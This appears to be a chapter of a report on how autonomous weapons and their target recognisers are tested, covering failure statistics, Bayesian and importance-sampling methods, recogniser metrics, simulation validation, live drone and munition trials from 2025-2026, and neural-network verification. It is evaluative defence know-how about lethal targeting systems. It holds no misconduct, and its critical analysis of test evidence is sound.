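One response is to have separate teams write different software for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that experiments with this approach improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 10% of scenes are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of the hard scenes and none of the others. Each program fails on 5% of all scenes, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25%. Even if the programs fail independently within the hard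 scenes, both fail on 2.5% of all scenes, ten times as many.

### Failure rates too small to test

Engineers found the limits of testing decades ago, when they worked on aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill. These systems were commonly required to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure this for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they could still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a crude estimate of the probability.

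*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

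Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by counting a more common event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would suffice, which a fleet of 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone. The method depends on a stable link between the common event and the rare one. Weapon testers could similarly count misclassifications that did not lead to a strike, but they would have to show that those that do lead to strikes occur for the same reasons.

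Ten years later, companies have driven distances that once looked unrealistic. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier independent analysis by the American insurance institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles.

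These are strong results for crashes and injuries, but they don't by themselves satisfy Kalra and Paddock's condition, which requires 275 million miles without a death, driven by an unchanged system. Waymo's mileage also comes from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so it provides little evidence about driving in snow. Above all, the company collected most of this evidence by operating a service, and an army that did the same would be testing its weapon on whoever happened to be in the search area.

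Most reliability claims for autonomous weapons are far weaker than one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers accept more risk from faults to reduce the risk from the enemy. Explosives and propellants are an exception. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the Pentagon typically requires their probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in 10 million. Demonstrating even the first figure by testing would take about 3 million failure-free trials, so engineers establish it by analysis.

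Testers with a simulator can run enough trials to support claims of 99% or 99.9% reliability in target selection. Butler and Finelli show that the testing burden depends on how many inputs the software handles in a mission. At a tenth of a second per test, reaching their one-in-a-billion goal takes over a million years for software that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for software that receives one a day. A munition that makes a few targeting decisions per flight is closer to the software that receives one input a day. At one second per simulated decision, 29,956 decisions take a little over eight hours. However, someone must also establish whether each decision was correct, and the results are only as good as the simulator's match to the battlefield.

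Specialists disagree about how far to pursue such numbers. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one standard, IEC 61508 on the safety of electronic control systems, does recommend statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

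### Starting from earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before trials begin, such as how an earlier version performed, how carefully the manufacturer works or what the bench tests showed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as probabilities, called the prior, and update them with the trial results.

Test results alone add little support for an ambitious reliability claim. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the system runs another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*), so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of another 1,000. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours on this evidence, an observer must practically have believed that figure before the test started.

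Conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid unjustified optimism in the prior. Assessors state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines the case of an expert who is not certain of her claim about a system's probability of failure. Suppose she is 99% sure that the probability is at most 0.1%. If she is wrong, the worst case is that the system always fails. The overall probability of failure could therefore be as high as 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%, nearly all of it due to her 1% doubt.

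Failure-free trials reduce that doubt, because a system that often fails would have been unlikely to pass them. Suppose the assessors believe with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and they want to show that it is at most some larger value *p*. The least favourable case is a rate of exactly ε if their belief is right and a rate just above *p* if it is wrong. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most *p* is at least

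θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

If ε = 0.1% and *p* = 1%, assessors who start out 90% sure of the lower failure rate need 83 failure-free trials to become 95% sure that the weapon is at least 99% reliable. Those who start out 80% sure need 173 trials, and those who start out 50% sure need 326. These numbers are only roughly comparable with the 299 trials of the classical formula, because that formula does not give the probability that the claim is true.

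Cutting the number of trials from 299 to 83 would save a great deal of money. That gives everyone involved a reason to be 90% sure, so the 90% figure needs an independent basis. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for using a developer's record: if all *k* of its earlier products met the goal and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and one out of one gives 67%. But the earlier products have to be similar to the new one, so a company's eight good radar seekers are weak evidence about its first camera-based classifier. Nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

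### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. Testers estimate how often each kind of scene occurs in use, *P*(*x*). They then choose a test distribution *Q*(*x*) that favours scenes likely to cause trouble, run *n* scenes drawn from it, and give each failure the weight *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*). The sum of the failures' weights, divided by *n*, estimates the failure rate in use.

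The earlier combination of smoke, a low sun and netting occurs by chance in one scene out of 10,000. If a classifier fails in half of these scenes and nowhere else, ordinary random trials would produce one failure in 20,000 scenes on average, and testers would need about a million scenes to see 50. With importance sampling, they might run 200 scenes, include the combination in half of them, and expect 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the combination's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 200 = 0.00005, again one in 20,000.

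The method needs far fewer runs, which makes it attractive for simulators in which testers can create smoke at will. But the estimate depends on a frequency that the enemy can change. If the combination appears in one scene out of ten, the failure rate rises to 5%. Testers can then recalculate the rate from the same 200 runs, using the new frequency.

An error that is harder to detect arises when the test distribution misses a dangerous condition. If the classifier also fails on wet cobblestones and the 200 scenes contain none, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the results. Importance sampling requires testers to know roughly where the failures are, so it is better at measuring a known weakness than at finding a new one.

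### Extrapolating from repairs

As engineers find and remove faults during development, a weapon usually fails less often. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this history and extrapolates it to the current version. The Department of Defense includes such curves among its methods for autonomous systems. They would save many trials if they were accurate, because the failures of earlier versions would count as evidence about the latest one.

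Butler and Finelli worked through an example with a program from an earlier experiment. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six faults. A straight line fits the logarithms fairly well:

ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) = 0.2358 − 1.415*i*,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the failure probability due to fault number *i*. Each fault is thus about a quarter as likely to appear as the one before, and the line predicts about 0.00006 once the engineers have repaired the sixth. To reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

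Growth curves are therefore not a shortcut to extreme reliability, but they look much better at modest levels. In the same example, finding the sixth fault takes only about 1,300 inputs on average, whereas showing a failure rate of 0.00006 by the zero-failure formula takes nearly 50,000. To get this saving, the developer has to trust that the line holds one step beyond the data.

Progress also slows because testers find and repair the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. The estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130, a less than fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much testing. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation, so repairing one of them hardly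 changes the failure rate.

Most growth models assume that each repair works and adds no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a serious weakness for safety-critical software, since there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The assumption is even less plausible for a learned classifier. Engineers often repair one by retraining it with added images of the scenes it got wrong, which can change its output on any image, including those it got right. A manager can still use the curve to see whether development is making progress and when further testing of the same design has stopped helping. But 299 fresh trials of the final version, drawn from the conditions of use, are much better evidence for accepting the finished weapon than a curve fitted to earlier versions.

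## Testing target recognition in simulation and in the field

The target recogniser, often a learned classifier, is the part of an autonomous weapon that determines whether an object in a camera image, infrared image or radar return is a target. Engineers can test it cheaply without the rest of the weapon by running it on images and counting its mistakes. Most evidence about recognition therefore comes from stored images and simulations, and engineers must rely on a small number of live trials to check whether the results hold in the field.

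### Scoring a recogniser on new images

Engineers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the classifier to the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and keep the test set (the held-out data) aside until the end. A classifier may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers and can partly memorise its training images, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones. The test set also becomes less useful if engineers repeatedly adjust the classifier after seeing its test score, because they gradually select versions that happen to suit those images.

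Splitting images at random into training and test sets can inflate a classifier's score. A drone that circles a parked tank for five minutes at 30 frames a second records 9,000 nearly identical pictures. If 8,000 of them go into the training set and the rest into the test set, the classifier is tested on pictures almost the same as those it trained on. Holding out whole flights for testing, or better still whole places and seasons, gives a more realistic score. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says test experts should make developers explain how they divided their data.

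Testers then measure the detection rate, which is the share of targets that the recogniser flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other objects that it flags. Most recognisers give each object a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but causes more false alarms, so a manufacturer who advertises a detection rate should also state the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

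### When targets are rare

Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. In an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, it will on average produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| All objects | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

The recogniser flags about 29 of the 1,000 objects, and only 9.5 / 29.3, or 32%, of those are targets. An analyst who checks every flagged image might still find this useful, since there are far fewer images to check and the recogniser rarely misses a target. But a weapon that engages whatever it flags would attack about 20 wrong objects to hit nine or ten targets. A single munition that dives at the first object it flags has about a one in three chance of hitting a target.

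Accuracy, the share of all objects that the recogniser labels correctly, hides this problem. The recogniser's accuracy here is 98%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%, because 990 of the 1,000 objects are not targets. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

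Precision, the share of flagged objects that are targets, is closer to what a commander needs to know, but it depends on the mix of objects, as the example of tanks and lorries showed. On a test set of 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same recogniser flags 475 targets and 10 others, so its precision is 98% instead of 32%.

Developers often combine precision and detection rate into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. For the recogniser above it is 0.48. A recogniser that finds only 32% of the targets but is right in 95% of its attacks also scores 0.48, although most commanders would much rather use it near a town. The Department of Defense warns that decision makers usually prefer one of two models with equal F1 scores, and asks testers to find out from users whether missed targets or mistaken attacks matter more.

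To make 90% of the attacks in this area correct at the same detection rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold can achieve part of this reduction, but the system then misses more targets. Engineers can also require two sensors to agree, which helps most when the sensors err independently. If a camera and an infrared sensor each have the rates above and their errors are independent, both flag 90% of targets but only 0.04% of other objects, and 96% of attacks are correct. However, a burning lorry next to a wrecked tank may fool both sensors. If half of each sensor's false alarms come from objects that also fool the other, just under half of attacks are correct.

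### What a confidence score means

A recogniser's score often looks like a probability. To check whether it can be read as one, testers group objects by score and calculate the share of targets in each group. If the recogniser is well calibrated, about 70% of the objects with scores near 0.7 are targets, as are about 90% of those with scores near 0.9. If only 60% of the objects with scores near 0.9 are targets, the recogniser is overconfident, and a designer who sets the threshold at 0.9 will get many more wrong attacks than expected.

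A recogniser can lose its calibration without any change in its software. Suppose it is well calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are targets. Among objects that score 0.9, there are then nine targets for each non-target. Now suppose it is used in an area with 99 non-targets for each target. If targets and non-targets look the same as they did in the test set, there are nine targets for every 99 non-targets among objects that score 0.9, and the chance that such an object is a target is 9 / 108, or about 8%. Engineers can easily correct the scores if they know the new mix, but a crew can only estimate it before launch.

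### Averages that hide a pattern

Like the classifier that failed only in snow, the recogniser with the 2% false-alarm rate may make its errors in a pattern that doesn't show in the average. The 990 other objects might include 40 fire engines, and the weapon might attack half of those and none of the other 950. A legal adviser would judge that very differently from a small chance of attacking any civilian vehicle. Testers therefore have to report false alarms by type of object, and both rates by light, weather, distance and background.

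A recogniser's average score also depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose it correctly labels 99% of 900 cars and 50% of 100 ambulances. Its average accuracy is 94% if every object counts equally, but 74.5% if the two classes do. Developers can also train a model to do better in its worst cases while accepting a lower average, so a buyer who ranks candidates by average score may reject the one that is safest to use.

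### When the images change

Every score so far applies only if the weapon's images in the field resemble those in the test set. Infrared images can easily differ because the camera records heat. A tank with a running engine on a cold night looks quite different from the same tank after an afternoon in the sun. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle and the ground may have similar temperatures, so the vehicle's outline can almost vanish. Images from above also change with altitude. A lorry that is 40 pixels long from one height is 10 pixels long from four times that height.

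The most direct way to measure distribution shift is to collect images in the new conditions, have people label them, and compare the recogniser's score on them with its score on the old test set. If it detects 95% of targets in summer images and 70% in winter ones, the shift has lowered its detection rate by 25 percentage points. The distortion tests by Arif and colleagues measured an artificial shift that changed blur and brightness but not the scenes, whereas a real winter changes many more things at once.

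Labelled images from an enemy's territory are scarce, so engineers also compare the images themselves, without labels. They might sort images into dark, medium and bright and compare the share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of training images in each group with the share *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of recent ones. A simple measure of the difference is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the shares were 10%, 60% and 30% in training and are now 50%, 40% and 10%, *D* is 0.4. Practical methods compare many features at once, including ones that the classifier computes internally.

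Engineers can use such a comparison to detect that the images have changed, but not to tell whether the change affects recognition. A recogniser may cope well with much darker images yet fail because of a slight change in the camera's image compression. The correct label can also change while the images stay the same. If the enemy starts to carry rocket launchers in ordinary civilian lorries, comparing images of the lorries will not reveal that they have become military vehicles.

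The Department of Defense recommends monitoring for drift, its term for performance that declines as conditions change. It notes that this may require instruments that no single mission needs. Equipping a munition that destroys itself in the attack is particularly difficult, because its images are lost unless it transmits them before impact.

Testers have to assess resistance to deliberate deception separately from performance in bad weather. A sensible programme has a team independent of the developer try to mislead the recogniser, reports the worst results as well as the average, and repeats the work after retraining. A good result shows resistance only to the kinds of deception the team tried.

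### From software to live trials

Engineers can use stored images to test whether a recogniser labels a tank correctly, but to test what the weapon does next, they need a simulation in which each decision changes the sensor's next image. In a software-only simulation, one program simulates the terrain and vehicles, and a sensor model generates the image that the weapon's camera would record. The recogniser labels the image, the guidance software selects a manoeuvre, and a flight model moves the simulated munition to its next position. Computers can run thousands of these flights at once, often faster than real time.

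The simulation should contain the weapon's actual software. The Department of Defense warns that using different software, or running it on a different operating system or processors, may miss important failures. A government therefore has to buy the right to use the manufacturer's code and keep staff who understand it. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so a simulation that runs it ten times faster may no longer show how it behaves.

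In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the weapon's real computer on a bench and connect it to the simulated world. They may also include the real sensor and project artificial scenes into it. This can expose a processor that overheats or labels an image half a second too late. But the bench has to run in real time, so it can simulate at most 144 ten-minute flights a day.

Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing mixes real and simulated elements in one exercise. Live elements are real people using real equipment, virtual elements are real people using simulated equipment, and constructive elements are simulated people using simulated equipment. For example, a real drone might fly over an empty range while its computer receives data about simulated enemy aircraft and a pilot in a simulator flies beside it. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive elements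 and adding virtual and live ones as the weapon matures.

According to the OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), an uncrewed YFQ-44A combat aircraft in a live-fire test in California located and targeted a "digital threat", then launched a real AIM-120 missile under human supervision. Such a test exercises the software's decisions and the missile's release without endangering a target aircraft. But if the threat existed only as data, the test can't show whether the aircraft's sensors would have recognised a real one.

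Engineers can also fly the real software on a substitute aircraft. The Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated flight to small drones, then to the X-62A, a modified fighter, and finally to the aircraft that will use the software in service. The substitutes are cheaper and testers know their behaviour well, but the results may not apply to the final aircraft if it vibrates more or has a different camera.

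### The gap between simulated and real sensors

A simulated camera image is usually too clean. A real camera shakes, dust settles on its lens, hot air blurs the horizon and software compresses the picture. These differences can strongly affect a learned recogniser even if a person barely notices them. A simulated test can therefore overstate or understate how well the recogniser will perform in the field. For example, a recogniser trained on real images may do worse in simulation because the simulated grass looks wrong.

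Simulated tests are most misleading when the training and test images come from the same simulator. If its designers drew tanks in more detail than civilian vehicles, the recogniser can learn to flag any detailed object. It can then score almost perfectly in every simulated test but mistake a real lorry for a tank, because real lorries are detailed too.

Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by automatically varying the light, weather, terrain, object positions and sensor noise from one scene to the next, so that the recogniser can't rely on any one accidental feature. Testers also use it to produce cases that nobody would have thought to write down. It works only within the ranges that somebody has set. If the simulation varies blur between zero and two pixels but the real camera blurs by four, even a million scenes will leave out the real condition. As with covering arrays, the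 failure rate over such scenes isn't the failure rate in use.

More runs can't correct a wrong sensor model. Suppose a munition misses its target in 10% of real searches, but the simulated camera is sharper than the real one and the simulated munition misses in only 1%. The error in the estimate has two parts:

estimated rate − real rate = (simulated rate − real rate) + sampling error.

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. The estimate will be 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 simulated searches and 0.00002 points after a trillion, but the true miss rate will still be ten times higher. Fifty live searches would be far more informative, because they would produce about five misses, while the simulation predicts one at most.

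### Checking a simulation against live results

To validate a simulation, testers choose conditions for a set of live trials, record the simulation's predictions, run the trials and compare the results with the predictions. They record the predictions first because engineers can adjust a simulation until it reproduces almost any known result. DOT&E's *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0* calls for a rigorous comparison using statistical methods such as hypothesis tests and regression, and for a clear justification if testers don't use them.

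A small number of live trials can give good evidence that a simulation is wrong, but only weak evidence that it is right. Suppose the simulation predicts that the recogniser will find 95% of targets. If it finds 16 of 20 in live trials, the simulation is probably too optimistic, because a result this bad would occur only 1.6% of the time if the prediction were right. Finding 18 of 20 would be compatible with the prediction, but a recogniser with a true detection rate of only 75% would also find at least 18 about 9% of the time.

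Flight recordings allow a more detailed comparison between simulation and field trials. Testers can check the distance at which the recogniser first flagged the target, how its score rose during the approach, and how much the target stood out from the background. They can also rebuild the flight in the simulator and see whether the recogniser gives the simulated images the same scores as the real ones. This may reveal that the two sets of images led to the same hit for different reasons.

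Live trials validate a simulation only for conditions close to those tested. The Department of Defense states that the available methods can't validate a simulation for conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour there may be highly nonlinear. Learned recognisers often behave nonlinearly, so agreement in dry weather and light rain doesn't justify trusting the simulation in snow. Conditions without live data, such as an attack through dense air defences, also tend to be the ones testers most want to simulate. Testers can still use a simulation to identify possible failures in those conditions, but they have little reason to trust its failure rates.

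### The US rules on simulations

American rules distinguish verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a simulation computes what its designers intended. Validation checks that it matches reality closely enough for its purpose, and accreditation is the official decision that testers may use it for that purpose. A simulation accredited for flight paths therefore isn't automatically acceptable for infrared recognition.

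The Department of Defense's general policy on verifying, validating and accrediting models and simulations is in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Its December 2024 manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations for operational and live-fire tests and replaces memoranda from 2002 and 2016. Another of its manuals, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), has the same date and sets procedures for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use artificial intelligence. AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence procurement, lists standard templates for the accreditation plan, the validation plan and the report on the results.

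A learned recogniser is a model, so the general policy applies to it as well as to the simulated world around it. But when the Department of Defense issued its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025, there were no published procedures or standards for validating and accrediting learned models. Test teams had detailed paperwork for the simulator but no agreed method for the recogniser, which was the hardest component to judge.

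### Live trials in 2025 and 2026

Several live trials in these two years went badly. Journalists report crashes more readily than uneventful flights, so these cases can't establish a failure rate, but they do show which faults remained after earlier testing. Most of those faults had little to do with target recognition.

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats from two companies off California when one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That April,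 the responsible Navy office had praised a successful demonstration in which the autonomy software controlled one company's boats. A demonstration like that is weak evidence about how boats and software from several companies will work together.

*When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that two months before the collision, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a single boat that rejects its inputs, but a stationary boat can endanger everything around it, as the July collision also showed. Testing the fallback on one boat in open water is unlikely to reveal this danger.

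Other boats did better. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a T38 Devil Ray ran for 192 hours without a crew or escort, travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific and returned by itself. This is good evidence of endurance and navigation, though the open ocean has little traffic to avoid. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined the Navy's progress with robotic and autonomous systems. Ceder's *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) covers the unclassified version of its report.

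Uncrewed aircraft also failed at basic tasks. In November 2025, a military aircraft over Florida released an Anduril Altius drone to test whether it could start flying and conduct surveillance. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards, according to an Air Force summary described in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which relays Reuters. Anduril's Ghost X helicopter drone had crashed during army training in Germany in January of that year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril blamed a rotor fault, which it said it had fixed. An army officer quoted by DroneXL (2025) said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold, which a test in mild weather would not reveal.

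The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that a General Atomics drone, which was competing with Anduril's YFQ-44A for an Air Force contract, had crashed. "This is exactly why we test," Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in a statement published by Breaking Defense. He has a point, since losing one aircraft during development may save many more, but only if investigators find the cause and engineers test the repaired version under the same conditions.

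The HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing, shows the starkest contrast between test results and later use. It hit nearly 100% of its targets in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. In Ukraine it reached the target in only 5 of 14 missions, according to internal German defence ministry data that Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026) cites from Politico. Helsing objected that 14 missions are too few for reliable statistics. They are too few for a precise figure, since 5 out of 14 is compatible at 95% confidence with any success rate from about 13% to 65%. But even 65% is far below the test results, so if the leaked data are correct and the missions were roughly independent, 14 missions were enough to show that the earlier rate did not carry over to Ukraine.

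The reports disagree about why the munitions failed. According to data cited from Politico, most failures came from technical faults rather than Russian electronic warfare. Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie*, relaying Bloomberg, describes trouble at launch, radio links lost to jamming, and missing guidance software meant to steer the munition without a pilot. Origo's *300 millió eurós üzlet* (2026) adds limited target recognition and says that catapult faults were the main reason only about a quarter of the munitions at the front took off. That figure and the 36% success rate evidently measure different things, because a munition has to take off to reach a target. Helsing rejected most of the claims and called the leaked data misleading or outdated.

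If these accounts are even partly right, the missions give little evidence of how well the HX-2's software recognises targets. A munition that fails to leave its catapult doesn't test the recogniser, and one flown without its guidance software tests a different product. Trial reports should therefore give separate results for launch, navigation, recognition and warhead. A single success rate can make a good recogniser look bad because the catapult is weak, or a poor one look good because an operator steered by hand.

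A rival German munition, Stark's Virtus, hit none of its targets in British trials in Kenya or German trials in Germany in October 2025, according to Focus.ua's *Поставлялись в Украину*, which relays the *Financial Times*. One aircraft lost control and crashed in woodland, and another's battery caught fire. Yeni Akit's *Alman Stark Defence fiyaskosu* reports four attempts. Four misses in four attempts are compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 53%, so they show that the weapon was not ready, but not how far from ready it was. Stark replied that it had crashed hundreds of times and that this is how it tests and develops its weapons.

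Both munitions passed tests with live warheads in November 2026, mostly at a range in Meppen, according to the German procurement agency's *Loitering Munition* (2026). The tests covered the final approach, the hit and the effect of the warhead, and the overall qualification was still under way. In both systems, an operator decides whether to strike, so the result doesn't show that either can select targets by itself. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*, citing Defense News, notes that the agency disclosed neither the number of launches nor the success rate. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether engineers have fixed the faults reported from Ukraine or whether the HX-2 has only done well on a test range again.

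## Mathematical proof and built-in limits on behaviour

Even a large number of trials covers only the inputs that testers tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program's output stays within defined bounds for every input in a defined set. Run-time assurance adds a simple monitor that keeps the weapon within set limits whatever its main software does. The Department of Defense lists both among its methods for testing autonomous systems. Both work best for limits on where, when and how often a weapon can strike, and neither can guarantee that the weapon recognises its target correctly.

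### Proving a bound by hand

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In many networks, the node then replaces a negative sum with zero. Engineers call a node that does this a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input and two ReLU nodes. Suppose a similar network sets how steeply a munition banks to get back to its planned track. The input *x* is the distance from the track in kilometres, positive to the right and negative to the left, and

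*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), bank angle = 20*a* + 20*b* degrees.

Engineers want to prove that the bank angle never exceeds 30° while the munition is within 1 km of the track. They can try to do this with interval bounds, sending the whole range of inputs through the network instead of a single number. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so the bank angle lies between 0° and 40°. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows *a* and *b* to both be 1. That can't happen, since the munition can't be on both sides of the track at once.

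Splitting the range of *x* at 0 solves the problem. For *x* from 0 to 1, *b* is 0 and the bank angle is at most 20°. For *x* from −1 to 0, *a* is 0 and the bank angle is again at most 20°. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. Even a million test flights would leave gaps between the tested values of *x*. But the proof covers only the stated claim, and a bank of 20° may still be too shallow to get the munition back to its track in time.

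Each ReLU node can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, splits a node into separate cases only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many nodes.

### From collision avoidance to images

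Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, takes in data on the speed and course of its own aircraft and of an intruder, and advises whether to turn. They used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

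Checking each property originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine years later, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases. In the other 47 they found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, and engineers can use it to see what to repair.

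The size of a network is a poor guide to what can be proved about it, because the range of inputs matters just as much. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, but the image changes in the competition were tiny. In one set of questions, each pixel could change by 1/255 of its brightness range, and in another the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Some types of network are also much harder to prove things about than others. One set of questions used two vision transformers, a type common in recent image recognition. The team that proposed them had deliberately made them small, with at most 76,000 parameters each.

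Another set of networks, trained to be easy to verify, sorted small photographs into ten classes. One labelled 84% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66% would keep the correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Haze or a shadow can easily change an image by more than that, so such a proof gives a commander little assurance about recognition in the field.

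Verification tools also contain bugs. The tool that came fourth in the main track gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but processors round, so an output that a tool finds just within a limit may cross it on the weapon's computer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce a proof with each positive answer so that others can check it.

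### What a formula can't express

The rule "stay inside this area" is easy to write as a formula. For a circle of radius *R* around the origin, the munition's coordinates must satisfy *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> ≤ *R*<sup>2</sup>, and the munition can measure both coordinates. Nobody can write a similar formula for "do not attack a civilian", because it would have to pick out, from the pixels alone, every image that shows a civilian. This is why the munition needs a learned recogniser. Some of the relevant facts aren't in the image, which may not show whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a hunter or a night watchman.

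Engineers can prove that a neural network will still label a particular photograph "bus" when the pixels change slightly. That proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same bus from behind. If the network labelled the original photograph "armoured vehicle", a proof of this kind would show only that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

Some questions in the competition use a second network to generate the images, in an attempt to cover more realistic changes. The proof then holds for every image the generator can produce from the chosen inputs. But someone still has to show that those images look like what a real camera would record, which is the same problem that arises in validating a simulation.

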